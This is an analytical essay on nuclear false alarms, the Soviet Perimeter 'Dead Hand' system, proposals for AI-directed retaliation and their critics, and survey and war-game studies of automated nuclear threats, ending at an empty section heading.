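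A machine that launched missiles in response to warnings at Strategic Air Command would have done so on 3 June and 6 June, and perhaps on 28 May, if six seconds was long enough to trigger it. But a simple program could have prevented these launches by comparing the warnings with the sensor data, as the officers did.

The bomber crews were carrying out a contingent response. Their duty officer had orders to alert them at any sign of attack, however doubtful, because the aircraft would have only minutes to escape. Starting the engines, like a takeoff under positive control, committed nobody to war, but it still carried some risk. Reporters asked whether Soviet officers might react to an American alert and start a chain reaction, and a Pentagon official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. Strategic Air Command later told its duty officer that, under most conditions,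 he should compare the warning with the sensor data before alerting the crews.

### September 1983 and January 1995: thinner records

On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet warning system reported a few American missiles. The officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was false. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds. There is no public timetable like Brown's for this incident, and most of the story comes from what Petrov said years afterwards.

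According to Kimball, Petrov said he broke with protocol and refused to pass the alert to Moscow. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz writes that Petrov reported a malfunction to his superiors. In the first account, one person's judgement kept the alarm from everyone above him, while in the second, his superiors knew about the alarm and accepted his explanation. Horowitz thinks nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. That is possible, but other people would still have had to decide to launch, and ground radars would have found no missiles.

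Petrov reasoned, as Kimball quotes him, that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". If, say, one real attack in a hundred would begin with so few missiles, but half of all malfunctions would show so few, then seeing only five multiplies the odds of a malfunction relative to an attack by fifty. In November 1979, the same reasoning would have wrongly favored a real attack, because the false alarm showed a huge one.

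On 25 January 1995 Russian radars detected a large research rocket launched from Norway. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice hadn't reached the radar crews. To them it looked like the start of an American attack, perhaps a single missile meant to blind Russia's defences before the rest arrived. President Boris Yeltsin said afterwards that he had activated his mobile nuclear command system. Here too, no reliable minute-by-minute public record exists. The alarm ended when it became clear that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

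Petrov's rule about small attacks would have helped less in 1995, because the attack people feared would have begun with one missile. The radar had also worked properly and detected a real rocket, but people misjudged the rocket's purpose.

The next table shows which kinds of automatic trigger would have launched missiles in each case.

| Alarm | Processed warning message | One kind of sensor | Two kinds of sensor | Nuclear explosions |
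|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Launch | No launch | No launch | No launch |
| June 1980 | Launch | No launch | No launch | No launch |
| September 1983 | Launch | Launch | No launch | No launch |
| January 1995 | Launch | Launch | Possible launch | No launch |

Requiring two kinds of sensor protects well against a broken sensor but less well against a rocket mistaken for an attack, because the rocket gives off real heat and returns a real radar echo. Checking where the rocket is heading would help, but the radar must first track it for a while.

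### What the near misses can prove

Senators Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had recognized that the data were bad and prevented any irrevocable step. GAO's auditors wrote that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis", and GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators have the stronger case that a launch was not close, since the sensors showed nothing and nobody brought the president into a conference. But an alert can do harm even if it doesn't lead to a launch. After the November alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger", and the American reply only annoyed Moscow further.

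The alarms show which safeguards worked. In both American cases, the most important one was a separate line from the sensors to the officers, which let them see that the sensor data didn't support the computer's warning. But the alarms can't show how likely the safeguards are to work next time. The six American threat assessments and the alarms of 1983 and 1995 make eight alarms without a launch, which rules out, with 95% confidence, only a chance of launch above about 31% per alarm. If all 999 conferences about possible threats count as tests, the limit falls to 0.3%, a hundredfold difference that comes entirely from what is counted as a close call.

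Both calculations also assume that the next alarm will resemble the earlier ones. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* points out that tension was low in November 1979, which made officers sceptical from the start. Scott Sagan argued that if the same faults had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political dispute, officers might have launched bombers, or done worse.

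False alarms also do not show how well people would recognise a real attack. Hart and Goldwater asked whether officers who handled bad data well could have coped with a real attack that arrived just after it. Brown similarly worried that repeated false alarms might cause people to ignore a real warning.

### Letting software judge the warning

These alarms are a reason to consider a more limited use of automation, in which software helps assess the warning but people still decide on the response. In *The Unavoidable Technology* (2021), Jessica Cox and Heather Williams argued more generally that AI could strengthen nuclear stability as well as threaten it.

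Part of the work of assessing warnings has been automated for decades. Brown told Carter in June 1980 that short missile flight times made a semi-automated warning system necessary, according to the Department of Defense. Marsh described errors that arose as computers tried to merge reports from several satellites into one message. One launch could appear as two if a satellite and a radar disagreed about where the missile had started, and debris could make four or five missiles look like thirty. Better software might resolve such errors in seconds.

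Marsh also pointed out that every minute saved in processing leaves another minute for the decision. Suppose AI halved the two minutes that the satellites need in Marsh's model, and made the two half-minute steps, classifying the launch and assessing the evidence, almost instant. That would save two minutes. A president with 14 to 21 minutes would have 10 to 14% more time, and one facing a submarine's missile would have at most five minutes instead of three. AI can't save much more, because the radar still can't detect the missile until it comes into view.

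Quickly rejecting a false alarm could be worth more. In November 1979, a program that compared the display with the raw sensor data might have exposed the false alarm before any aircraft took off. After June 1980, NORAD added similar programs that checked each outgoing message against the data that went into it. Horowitz suggests that faster recognition might also let leaders think more slowly and carefully. In theory, that would reduce the pressure to strike early because of a false warning.

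### How the gain could be lost

Horowitz's first objection is about training data. Nobody has examples of a large nuclear attack, so developers would have to train a machine-learning system on simulated ones. They would have plenty of data on harmless events, including thousands of missile tests, and the system could become very good at dismissing those. But the worst false alarms came from events that nobody had planned for. The November 1979 alarm would have been especially hard to dismiss, because the false attack was a simulation. A system trained on simulated attacks might have identified it as a real attack with great confidence, unless it also checked whether the satellites and radars had detected anything.

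Spoofing is harder to test for than ordinary faults, because an enemy can keep trying signals until one works. Horowitz warns that an adversary or a third party might deceive or hack a warning algorithm. An enemy could fake an attack to provoke a launch, or train the system to dismiss a real one. Merging all the data into a single judgement might make such deception easier. In June 1980 officers grew suspicious partly because their screens didn't match, and they would have lost that clue if one program had sent every command post the same assessment.

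Automation bias can also make a more accurate warning system more dangerous, because officers who trust it more catch fewer of its errors. Suppose today's system wrongly reports an attack in 1% of difficult cases and officers catch nine of every ten errors, so one false alarm per thousand cases gets through. A better system makes half as many errors, but officers catch only half of them, so 2.5 per thousand get through. Governments might also decide that a good machine needs fewer officers, in which case there might be nobody like Petrov on duty.

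Horowitz expects trust in AI to change as the technology matures. At first, people may expect too much of a new system and miss its mistakes. After some failures, they may trust it less than it deserves and disregard a correct warning that arrives in time. Ideally, trust would match how well the system works. That is hard to achieve for nuclear warning because officers would almost never see how the system performs in a real attack and could learn only from tests and false alarms.

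Horowitz's view that nervous governments will take the most risks with automation applies here too. A government that is confident it could retaliate can treat an AI assessment as one piece of evidence and wait for more. A nervous government has more to gain from two extra minutes, but it is also more likely to act on the AI's first assessment.

Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued in 2024 that AI in nuclear command brings both opportunities and risks. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), they report that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work continues in areas such as the cybersecurity of nuclear communications. The Pentagon is concentrating on using AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and has used it to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran.

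That could still affect nuclear warning. As described earlier, intelligence was once one of the indications that could produce a high-confidence report of attack. If AI analysts told a president that war was likely, the president might believe a doubtful radar signal that would otherwise have seemed absurd, even though the radar system itself used no AI.

### What governments have promised

Horowitz writes that the United States, Britain, France and China have said they will keep AI out of key decisions about nuclear weapons. In 2022, the United States promised to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person would take part in every step that is essential to "informing" or carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Because it includes "informing", the promise appears to cover the assessment of warnings as well as the launch. Britain and France joined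 the United States that year in a similar statement to the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Scharre and Depp call the 2024 agreement between China and the United States on human control a valuable first step, but describe overall progress as modest. The agreement is narrower than the American promise because it covers control over the use of nuclear weapons and does not mention the information used to make that decision. The other five nuclear-armed states, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, are not on Horowitz's list, which he offers only as examples.

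The promises don't specify how much a person must do. An officer who has thirty seconds to approve a machine's assessment, and no way to see the sensor data, still counts as a human in the loop. The officers of 1979 and 1980 could see the sensor data directly, telephone other command posts and say that they had no confidence in the computer. In November 2026, the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* called for agreements that would turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. None of the four governments' statements requires such safeguards, and other countries would find it hard to check whether they existed.

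The promises would also allow a system that decides by itself when to give a person the power to launch. If an officer in a bunker makes the final choice, a government could say that a human was in control, even if a machine had judged that the country was under attack and its leaders were dead.

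## Perimeter: the Soviet system meant to let leaders wait

In Perimeter, the Soviet system also known as "Dead Hand", machines probably determined whether an attack had occurred, and an officer in a bunker made the final choice about whether to launch. Two Russians who described the system to an American journalist in 2009 said it was meant to stop Soviet leaders from launching too early. If they were right, Perimeter is the closest real case of a government automating part of a response to give its leaders more time to decide.

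### Leaders who might not live to give the order

By the late 1970s, Soviet leaders feared "decapitation", a nuclear strike that would kill them before they could order a reply. In a 2009 interview with Daily Kos, David Hoffman, a journalist who wrote about Perimeter in his 2009 book *The Dead Hand*, linked this fear to NATO's plan to put Pershing II missiles in Europe. The accurate Pershings reached West Germany in December 1983. Thompson (2009) writes in the Wired article *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* that Soviet planners assumed they would have only 10 to 15 minutes between detecting an attack on radar and the first impact.

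Vitalii Kataev, who worked in the Communist Party's defence department, thought the Pershings must be aimed at the leadership in Moscow, because they couldn't reach most Soviet missiles. He said this in an interview collected for the Pentagon in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). His department considered the early 1980s a "pre-wartime period" and kept someone on duty every night.

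Soviet planners worried more about the order to fire than about the weapons. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) cites a Soviet document which assumed that only about 15% of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. American presidents had given some commanders advance authority to launch, but Blair (2014) writes that Soviet leaders rejected this because it went against their tradition of tight central control. If the few people in Moscow who could order a launch died, the surviving crews might wait for an order that nobody could give. An automatic backup makes most sense for a country in this position, as the threshold formula showed.

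### From the first alarm to the last rocket

According to Podvig, the Soviet command system physically could not carry out a launch order in peacetime. Leaders first had to issue a "preliminary command". After a warning, a duty officer at the General Staff, the military's central headquarters, would set up a conference call, probably with the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would send the command from portable terminals. The command opened the channels for a launch order and authorised a reserve command post to launch if certain conditions were met. It didn't launch anything itself, so leaders could issue it on weaker evidence than they would need for a launch.

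Leaders could also activate Perimeter before anyone had detected an attack, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited.

Once it was switched on, Perimeter monitored seismic, radiation and air pressure sensors for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, according to Thompson. If it detected any, it checked whether the links to the General Staff still worked. If they didn't, it passed the authority to launch to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.

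The last step solved the problem of broken communications. Command rockets would take off from hardened silos and broadcast the launch order and codes for 20 to 50 minutes as they flew over the missile fields. Missiles in silos could then launch without crew action, and submarines and bombers could probably receive the signal too. The Soviet Union tested this on 13 November 1984. *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009) describes how a rocket left a test site near the Volga and, about forty minutes later, an intercontinental missile rose from a silo in Kazakhstan. Western satellites detected both launches, but analysts found nothing unusual in them.

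| Step | Who or what carried it out |
|---|---|
| Switching the system on | Political and military leaders |
| Detecting nuclear explosions | Sensors |
| Checking the links to the General Staff | Machines |
| Giving the bunker authority to launch | Machines, with the leaders' earlier permission |
| Firing the command rockets | Duty officers, in most accounts |
| Launching the missiles in silos | Machines, on a signal from the rockets |

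### Whether a person made the final choice

The accounts differ most on the fifth step. In December 1992 Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general who had been responsible for the Soviet missile forces' control systems, told Hines and colleagues that light, radioactivity and pressure would together trigger the command rockets. "There was no need for anyone to push a button," he said.

Nine months later, the missile engineer Viktor Surikov gave Hines and colleagues a different account. He said that he and his staff had designed such a trigger and that two senior officials had approved it. But Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it on the advice of Korobushin himself, and the trigger "was never realized".

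A document from the time supports Surikov's account. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2006), which Podvig runs, reports that in 1985 Oleg Belyakov, the head of the party's military industry department, complained that a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received enough attention. The command rockets had already flown by then, so the existing system was evidently not the fully automatic one Belyakov wanted.

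The 2001 chapter describes one automatic design that officials rejected. Leaders would have switched Perimeter on after the first signs of an attack, and it would have launched the command rockets after a set time unless someone stopped it. Officials worried that they might not be able to stop the launch, a weakness that Winnefeld's delayed order shares.

Blair nevertheless wrote in 2014 that the Soviet Union had "automated retaliation". Podvig had earlier objected that Blair was treating separate parts of the system as one. Missiles could leave their silos without help from their crews, but that doesn't show a machine could decide to launch them. *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) quotes Hoffman's book, which calls the system "ultrafast and automated" once the leadership had given the order. That phrase fits the rockets' broadcast, but it doesn't settle whether an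 officer first had to approve launching the rockets.

Podvig has the better evidence, though he has become more cautious. In 2006 he flatly denied that Perimeter had an automatic response. In 2025 he wrote that no outsider knows how much freedom the officers in the reserve post would have had. He still concluded from Soviet documents that the system never operated in an automatic mode.

An officer who had to approve the launch might not have been much of a safeguard. Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel, told Thompson, "I cannot say if I would push the button." Thompson pointed out that soldiers learn to follow checklists, and by then every item on Perimeter's would have been ticked.

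An accident in the mid-1970s gives some reason for hope. Podvig reports that a fault sent about thirty missile-force command centres an order to go on combat alert, and only one obeyed, because the others recognised the mistake. But they received the order in peacetime, and it only told them to raise their readiness. An officer in Perimeter's bunker would have had sensors indicating nuclear explosions and a headquarters that didn't answer.

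### A system to restrain its owners

Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, another of Thompson's sources, said that Perimeter was meant to keep an overeager Soviet leader or general from launching too soon. Yarynich said it existed "to avoid a tragic mistake". Zheleznyakov called it a way "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists", who would know that the country would take revenge whatever happened. Thompson explains that if radar picked up something ambiguous, the leaders could switch Perimeter on and wait, then switch it off if the signal turned out to be a flock of geese.

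The reasoning is sound, because a device triggered only by explosions lets leaders wait out a missile's whole flight. Perimeter also gave them an option during an alarm besides launching or holding back, which might have mattered to a leader whose generals were demanding action.

Soviet leaders would still have had to hurry if Perimeter was off when an alarm came. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) estimates that Russia's radars would give its leaders 10 minutes to respond to a missile fired by a submarine in the Norwegian Sea, about half the time Americans could expect. The three officials would have to join the call and agree within that time. But they would be agreeing only to prepare a launch, so a mistake would do far less harm than a mistaken launch.

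Switching Perimeter on also created a risk. When Hines asked Korobushin whether an earthquake might trigger the system, Korobushin answered that it was off except in a crisis. That addresses the risk from earthquakes in peacetime, but not during a crisis. In a conventional war, bombs could cut the lines to the General Staff. The check on communications would then offer little protection, and safety would depend on the explosion sensors and the officer.

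A single nuclear explosion could also mislead the officer in the bunker. Podvig writes that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate against one missile or even one detonation, which they would probably have taken for an accident. But if that warhead hit Moscow, they wouldn't be alive to decide. The officer would see an explosion and lose contact with the leaders, as in a deliberate attempt to kill them, and might have no way to tell the difference.

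### How Soviet and Russian leaders handled alarms

No public record shows a Soviet or Russian leader waiting because Perimeter was on. Most of the known Soviet alarms came too early to show this, before the 1984 test of the command rockets. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran its computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official, without telling headquarters. A warning of the simulated Chinese attack reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff's, and officers cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the predicted impact. In March 1979 a computer treated an American missile path used for calibration as real. In September 1983 Petrov judged another alarm false.

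None of these alarms set off the procedure for retaliation. Podvig gives several reasons why officers already waited without Perimeter. They knew the warning system was unreliable, they expected a nuclear war to begin only after a long crisis, and their plans didn't require them to fire before an attack landed. In terms of the earlier model, the chance of a launch on a false alarm may already have been low, in which case Perimeter could have done little to reduce it.

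The Norwegian rocket launch of January 1995 caused the only well-known alarm after Perimeter's test. Leaders could in theory have issued the preliminary command and waited, but Podvig finds no account suggesting that they did. He also doubts Yeltsin's claim to have used his nuclear terminal that day. No disinterested source has confirmed the claim, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin the next day.

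Perimeter may have restrained Soviet leaders in ways this record doesn't show. A leader might have waited during an alarm that remains secret, or worried less in general. But the argument that it did restrain them rests on what a few people said about the system's purpose. Yarynich and Blair were already writing about Perimeter in 1993, but even the earliest of these accounts came years after the decisions they explain.

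In the interviews of 1992 and 1993, Korobushin also described a different purpose for the system, which was to guarantee retaliation. He brought up Dead Hand when Hines asked about Presidential Directive 59, a 1980 American directive that press accounts had linked to early strikes on the Soviet leadership. Korobushin answered that the directive "would have been futile", because the missiles would launch even if every leader was dead. Neither he nor Surikov mentioned hotheads. The two purposes are compatible, since guaranteed retaliation makes it safe to wait. But the system's builders could have set out to guarantee retaliation and noticed only later that it also let leaders wait.

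### The plans for a fast launch continued

If Perimeter made it safe to wait, the Soviet military had less need to be able to launch before an attack landed. The military kept working on faster launches anyway, although the sources disagree about how early it planned to fire.

Gennady Khromov, who worked with the Soviet Military Industrial Commission from the 1960s, left Podvig two handwritten notes, which the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019) published. In them, Khromov distinguishes launch on warning, before any warhead lands, from a strike that begins after the first warheads have landed but while others are still on their way. Podvig calls the second kind "launch from under attack", which is later than what American officials meant by "launch under attack". Khromov said the Soviet Union never relied on launch on warning. Leaders could give the order only after nuclear explosions on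 Soviet territory, and the main plan was to ride out the attack, partly because that gave them more time to decide.

If Khromov was right, Soviet leaders hardly needed a machine to stop them from firing on a radar signal, because they already planned to wait. Perimeter would still have mattered, since waiting makes sense only if someone can send the launch order afterwards. But Perimeter would have been only one source of restraint, along with others such as the locks on the missiles and the rule about explosions.

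Korobushin gave nearly the opposite account. He said the main objective was a system that could launch as soon as sensors detected an attack, and he believed his forces had achieved it. Radar would confirm the attack about 14 minutes before the first impact, the order would take 13 seconds to reach the launch sites, and the missiles could be ready in 60 seconds. On these figures, leaders who took ten minutes to decide would still have had almost three minutes to spare. That calculation makes sense only for a launch before impact. The same sequence would take just over 11 minutes, which might have been too slow against the Pershings. By Thompson's account, they left only 10 to 15 minutes from first detection.

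Surikov, who had worked on the system, went further and said that the basic Soviet position was to strike first, because truly knowledgeable officials didn't believe that their forces and communications could survive an attack and respond effectively. This counts against the claim of restraint, because guaranteed retaliation gives leaders a reason to wait only if they believe in it. Surikov may, however, have been thinking of the system without his automatic trigger.

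Other writers agree with Korobushin about how quickly the Soviet Union planned to launch. Blair wrote that it adopted both launch on warning and the dead hand, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* describes the whole Soviet command system as built around launch on warning. The 2001 chapter also called launch on warning the main option, but Podvig later revised that view based on Khromov's notes.

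Even in Podvig's account, the Soviet Union was moving towards faster retaliation in the early 1980s, while it was developing Perimeter. It spent heavily to strengthen its missiles so that they could launch between nuclear explosions and fly through the debris. Khromov thought that combining early and late retaliation would make an attacker less confident. It would also have let leaders choose either one during an alarm, so Perimeter could restrain them only if they chose to rely on it.

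### Why the Soviet Union kept it secret

Belyakov's 1985 memo proposed switching on the fully automatic system in a crisis "with a notification to the adversary". He seems to have understood that a secret machine can't deter an attacker. The 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove* makes the same point with a Soviet doomsday machine that is being kept secret until a party congress. But Podvig found that the idea had too little support among Soviet leaders, and the Soviet Union never announced Perimeter either. Years later, former senior American officials told Thompson that they had never heard of it. "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that," said James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, when Thompson told him about it.

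The secrecy fits the claim that Perimeter was meant to restrain Soviet leaders, since a system that only they knew about could calm only them. But the Soviet Union kept most military matters secret. Podvig points out that it never explained to the United States even its general policy of delaying retaliation until it had confirmed an attack, which might have reassured Washington. Secrecy would also have helped the rockets survive by hiding them from American targeters. The secrecy therefore suggests that Perimeter was not mainly a public threat, but it is weaker evidence that its builders wanted to restrain anyone.

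Lowther and McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, write that the United States learned of Perimeter and then used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not directly target the Soviet leadership. If so, the system had some deterrent effect despite the secrecy. Their account is hard to reconcile with the surprise of Thompson's American sources, unless very few people in Washington knew about Perimeter.

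### Perimeter today

Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, said in an interview cited by Lowther and McGiffin that Perimeter was working and had been improved. Yarynich told Thompson in 2009 that it was continuously being upgraded. Neither statement shows how much of the decision a machine now makes. The 2001 chapter describes Perimeter as a reserve communication channel whose rockets need a human order to launch, but the chapter is 25 years old and relies on a few public reports.

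Russia's declared policy has moved towards a faster response. Its 2020 nuclear doctrine reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if it received reliable data about a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies, and a 2024 revision added mass launches of other air and space weapons. Dvorkin (2015), a retired general of the missile forces, had already written that there was "absolutely no reason" to think current strategies had dropped launch on warning. Podvig suspects the doctrine is partly meant to keep an attacker uncertain. He argues that Russia's geography still gives it little warning, so its command system probably still works much as the Soviet one did.

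### The proposal for an American dead hand

The United States once had most of the parts for a similar system. According to Thompson, it built command rockets that could broadcast launch orders and sensors that could detect nuclear explosions around the world, but never connected them for fear of an accident. In August 2019, Lowther and McGiffin argued that the United States might now need an automated system based on artificial intelligence.

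They were worried about new weapons that shorten the decision window. A hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch, and stealthy cruise missiles might arrive without any useful warning and destroy the command system first. A president might have at most six minutes to decide. They considered three other remedies:

- The United States could make its forces better able to survive a first strike, for example with missiles on roads and railways. This would mean accepting many American deaths before any reply, and a radical change to a modernisation plan that already cost $494 billion over ten years.
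- It could improve its intelligence and strike first when an attack seemed imminent. They called this contrary to American values but possibly better than destruction.
- It could place its own fast or stealthy weapons near its rivals, so that they faced the same time pressure and had a reason to negotiate. This would fail if one nuclear power refused to take part.

In their fourth option, the president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. Artificial intelligence would then detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the forces. They acknowledged that this went well beyond Perimeter, because the system would act on its own assessment of the incoming threat. One problem they listed was that nobody can learn nuclear war by repeated play, the way a program learns the board game Go. They called artificial intelligence "no panacea" and said that whether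 America built such a system was not their primary concern. They mainly wanted readers to take the loss of time seriously.

Critics responded quickly. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), a report for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, described the plan as giving artificial intelligence control over the launch button. *Whither Skynet?* (O’Brien, 2019) accepted that Russia was fielding threatening new weapons but argued that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue". Field's description is a little unfair, since a president would have approved every response beforehand. But the machine would still decide whether an attack was happening and which response to use, the judgements that went wrong in the false alarms.

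The plan also has the president decide at a calmer time, before an attack, rather than giving more time during one. The president could spend months considering hypothetical attacks but would know nothing about the real one. During an attack, the system would use the missiles' flight time to launch, whereas Perimeter left that time for checking the warning.

It is also unclear whether speed would help against these weapons. Faster software can save time in assessing a signal, but it can't assess a stealthy missile that no sensor has picked up. A quick launch would not save the Americans in the path of the incoming warheads, so most of the deaths that Lowther and McGiffin count against riding out an attack would also happen under their plan. The plan's advantage is that the order to fire might go out, and the missiles might leave their silos, before the warheads hit. Submarines at sea already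 protect many of the weapons. If the danger is that nobody will be left to give the order, a system that waited for explosions would address it without firing on a sensor's warning.

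## Experiments with politicians, the public, officers and AI models

There are few historical cases of automated retaliation, so researchers have used surveys and games instead. So far, they have mostly studied how people respond to a rival's threats or a machine's advice. Only some of this work is relevant to whether guaranteed retaliation gives leaders more time to decide.

### An automated threat against Britain

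Schwartz and Horowitz asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin is still in power and warns that Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

In one version of the story, Putin would make the final decision to launch. In the other, Russia's AI systems would make it, launching automatically if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order and, in the second version, that the system is on. Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this red line, and said whether Britain should join NATO in crossing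 it.

Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment three times. Study 1, in September 2023, included 800 British citizens. Study 2, in February 2024, included about 1,060 participants and left out the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real system might let a person override it. Study 3, in October 2024, used the Study 2 wording with 117 members of Parliament (MPs). Because there were so few participants, each MP read both versions, in random order.

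| Effect of automating the threat | Study 1: public | Study 2: public | Study 3: MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use seems likelier if NATO crosses the line | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes | No, about 39% either way |
| Less support for crossing the line | Yes | No significant difference | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Accidental nuclear use seems likelier | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No significant difference |

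In Study 1, the share strongly opposed to crossing the line rose from 10.9% to 20%. But between 42% and 47% still supported crossing it, perhaps because Britain has promised to defend Estonia and some participants thought Russia was bluffing. Automation made no significant difference to how threatening people found Russia, or to their support for military spending or nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected a difference, but any explicit nuclear threat produced views so strong that they had little room to change.

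The public's answers also give a reason to resist the machine. A threat works by making defiance more dangerous than obedience. Automation raised the perceived chance of a nuclear strike by 12.3 points if NATO crossed the line, but it raised the perceived chance of an accidental strike by slightly more if NATO *didn't* cross it. By those estimates, backing down reduced the danger to Britain no more when the threat came from the machine than when it came from Putin. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident might make people back down. That would make sense if Russia would then turn the system off, but nothing in the story indicates that it would.

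### Why the MPs backed down

The MPs' answers are harder to explain because they thought a nuclear strike was no more likely under the automated threat, yet were less willing to risk one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the automated threat, partly because nobody can bargain with a computer, and so chose the safer course.

A leader who weighed only the odds wouldn't do this. Suppose one urn contains 100 balls, 39 of them red, while another contains 100 balls, of which anywhere from 0 to 78 are red, with every number equally likely. The chance of drawing a red ball is 39% for both, but many people would rather avoid the second urn. MPs may have felt the same way about a machine whose behaviour they couldn't predict.

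The other suggestion is that MPs might find backing down easier to justify to voters if they could point to an unprecedented automated system. This fits the numbers more easily, because it could be true even if MPs saw no difference in the danger. The study didn't test either explanation.

The result could also be due to chance. If automation had no effect, a difference as large as the MPs' nine points would still appear in about one in 50 such studies. The MPs answered three main questions, which raises the chance of at least one such result to about 6%. In Study 2, which had many more participants, the same difference wasn't statistically significant.

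In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (August 2026), Schwartz and Horowitz argued that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Results from Study 1 and from the MPs support this, though only Study 1 found both that the threat was more believable and that people were less willing to defy it. The scenario may also have made the threat look stronger than a real one, because participants knew for certain that the machine was on, whereas a real government would have to guess. But Britain's promise to defend Estonia gave participants an unusually strong reason to resist.

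These studies are about coercion, the use of threats to change what someone else does. The machine belongs to the attacker, and the participants speak for the country it threatens. No participant took Putin's role, so the studies can't show whether having such a machine would make its owner more patient. Unlike Perimeter, the machine would also respond to conventional fighting. Britain could take as long as it liked to decide without triggering it, but Russian troops would be occupying Estonia in the meantime.

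### Teams that might lose control of their weapons

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a war game that included the fear of losing the means to retaliate. Its 580 players formed 115 teams and played at places including the US Naval War College, MIT, Norway and Thailand. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country. In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbour had stirred up a revolt in a disputed region. In the second, the neighbour invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

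The researchers randomly assigned teams to have a way to hack the neighbour's nuclear command system, to learn that the neighbour could hack theirs, to face both situations, or to face neither. An attack by either side would probably succeed and would stop the victim from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time.

| Who could hack the other's nuclear command | Teams that put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Teams that used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
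|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 38% | 11% |
| Only the team | 41% | 21% |
| Only the neighbour | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, none of the teams that only the neighbour could hack launched, though they should have been the quickest to do so if the fear of losing their weapons had made players hasty. On those teams, 60% of players said the weakness made them more restrained about nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 48% said so in the second.

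This counts against a premise of the case for automation, that leaders who might lose the chance to retaliate will rush to act. But some of these players held back because they doubted that their weapons would work, not out of patience. The sample was also small. If the teams were evenly divided, each group had about 29, and zero launches among 29 teams is compatible with a true launch rate of up to 10%.

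The players weren't under the pressure of a missile warning, either. They had about three hours for both scenarios, with no warheads on the way. A hacker who might strike at an unknown time gives a leader less reason to act in the next ten minutes than a missile that will land in fifteen. The result is therefore better evidence about decisions made during a tense week than about those made in the last minutes of an alarm.

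Being able to hack the neighbour was more dangerous. The instructions described the team's own cyber weapon and the neighbour's in almost the same words, including the doubts about how long access would last, but players trusted their own more. In the second scenario, 82% of the teams that had the weapon but weren't vulnerable themselves used it, as did 92% of those that had it and were vulnerable. About 30% of the teams without the weapon still included it in their plans. Forty-three teams planned to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces, and 39 of them planned to hack its command system, often along with air strikes or other attacks.

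One vulnerable team said it would hack the neighbour "to buy time in preventing nuclear attack". A successful hack would give the team more time, but a neighbour that discovered the hack might have to decide quickly whether it could still retaliate.

Many vulnerable teams also turned to automation, or gave lower commanders advance authority to launch. One team wanted to announce its "dead hand" orders to discourage an attack. Another authorised commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, so a computer failure that looked like hacking might have led them to launch. A third planned to tell the world that every nuclear site could launch on its own authority if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war.

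These plans support the prediction by Horowitz and colleagues that governments afraid of losing their ability to retaliate would be the most tempted to automate. They also show how easily a guarantee against a nuclear attack can become a threat against something else. But the game couldn't show whether automation made anyone more patient, because each team wrote one plan per scenario and never saw the neighbour's response. No team therefore faced a false alarm with its automated system running.

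Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the cyber weapons stronger than they expect real ones to be. A cyberattack could probably disable a country's entire nuclear command only if that command were very centralised and had few backups. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, a later article, argues that highly centralised command nodes can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. Spreading out the command network would make such attacks less tempting without automating the launch.

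### Reactions to a rival's AI

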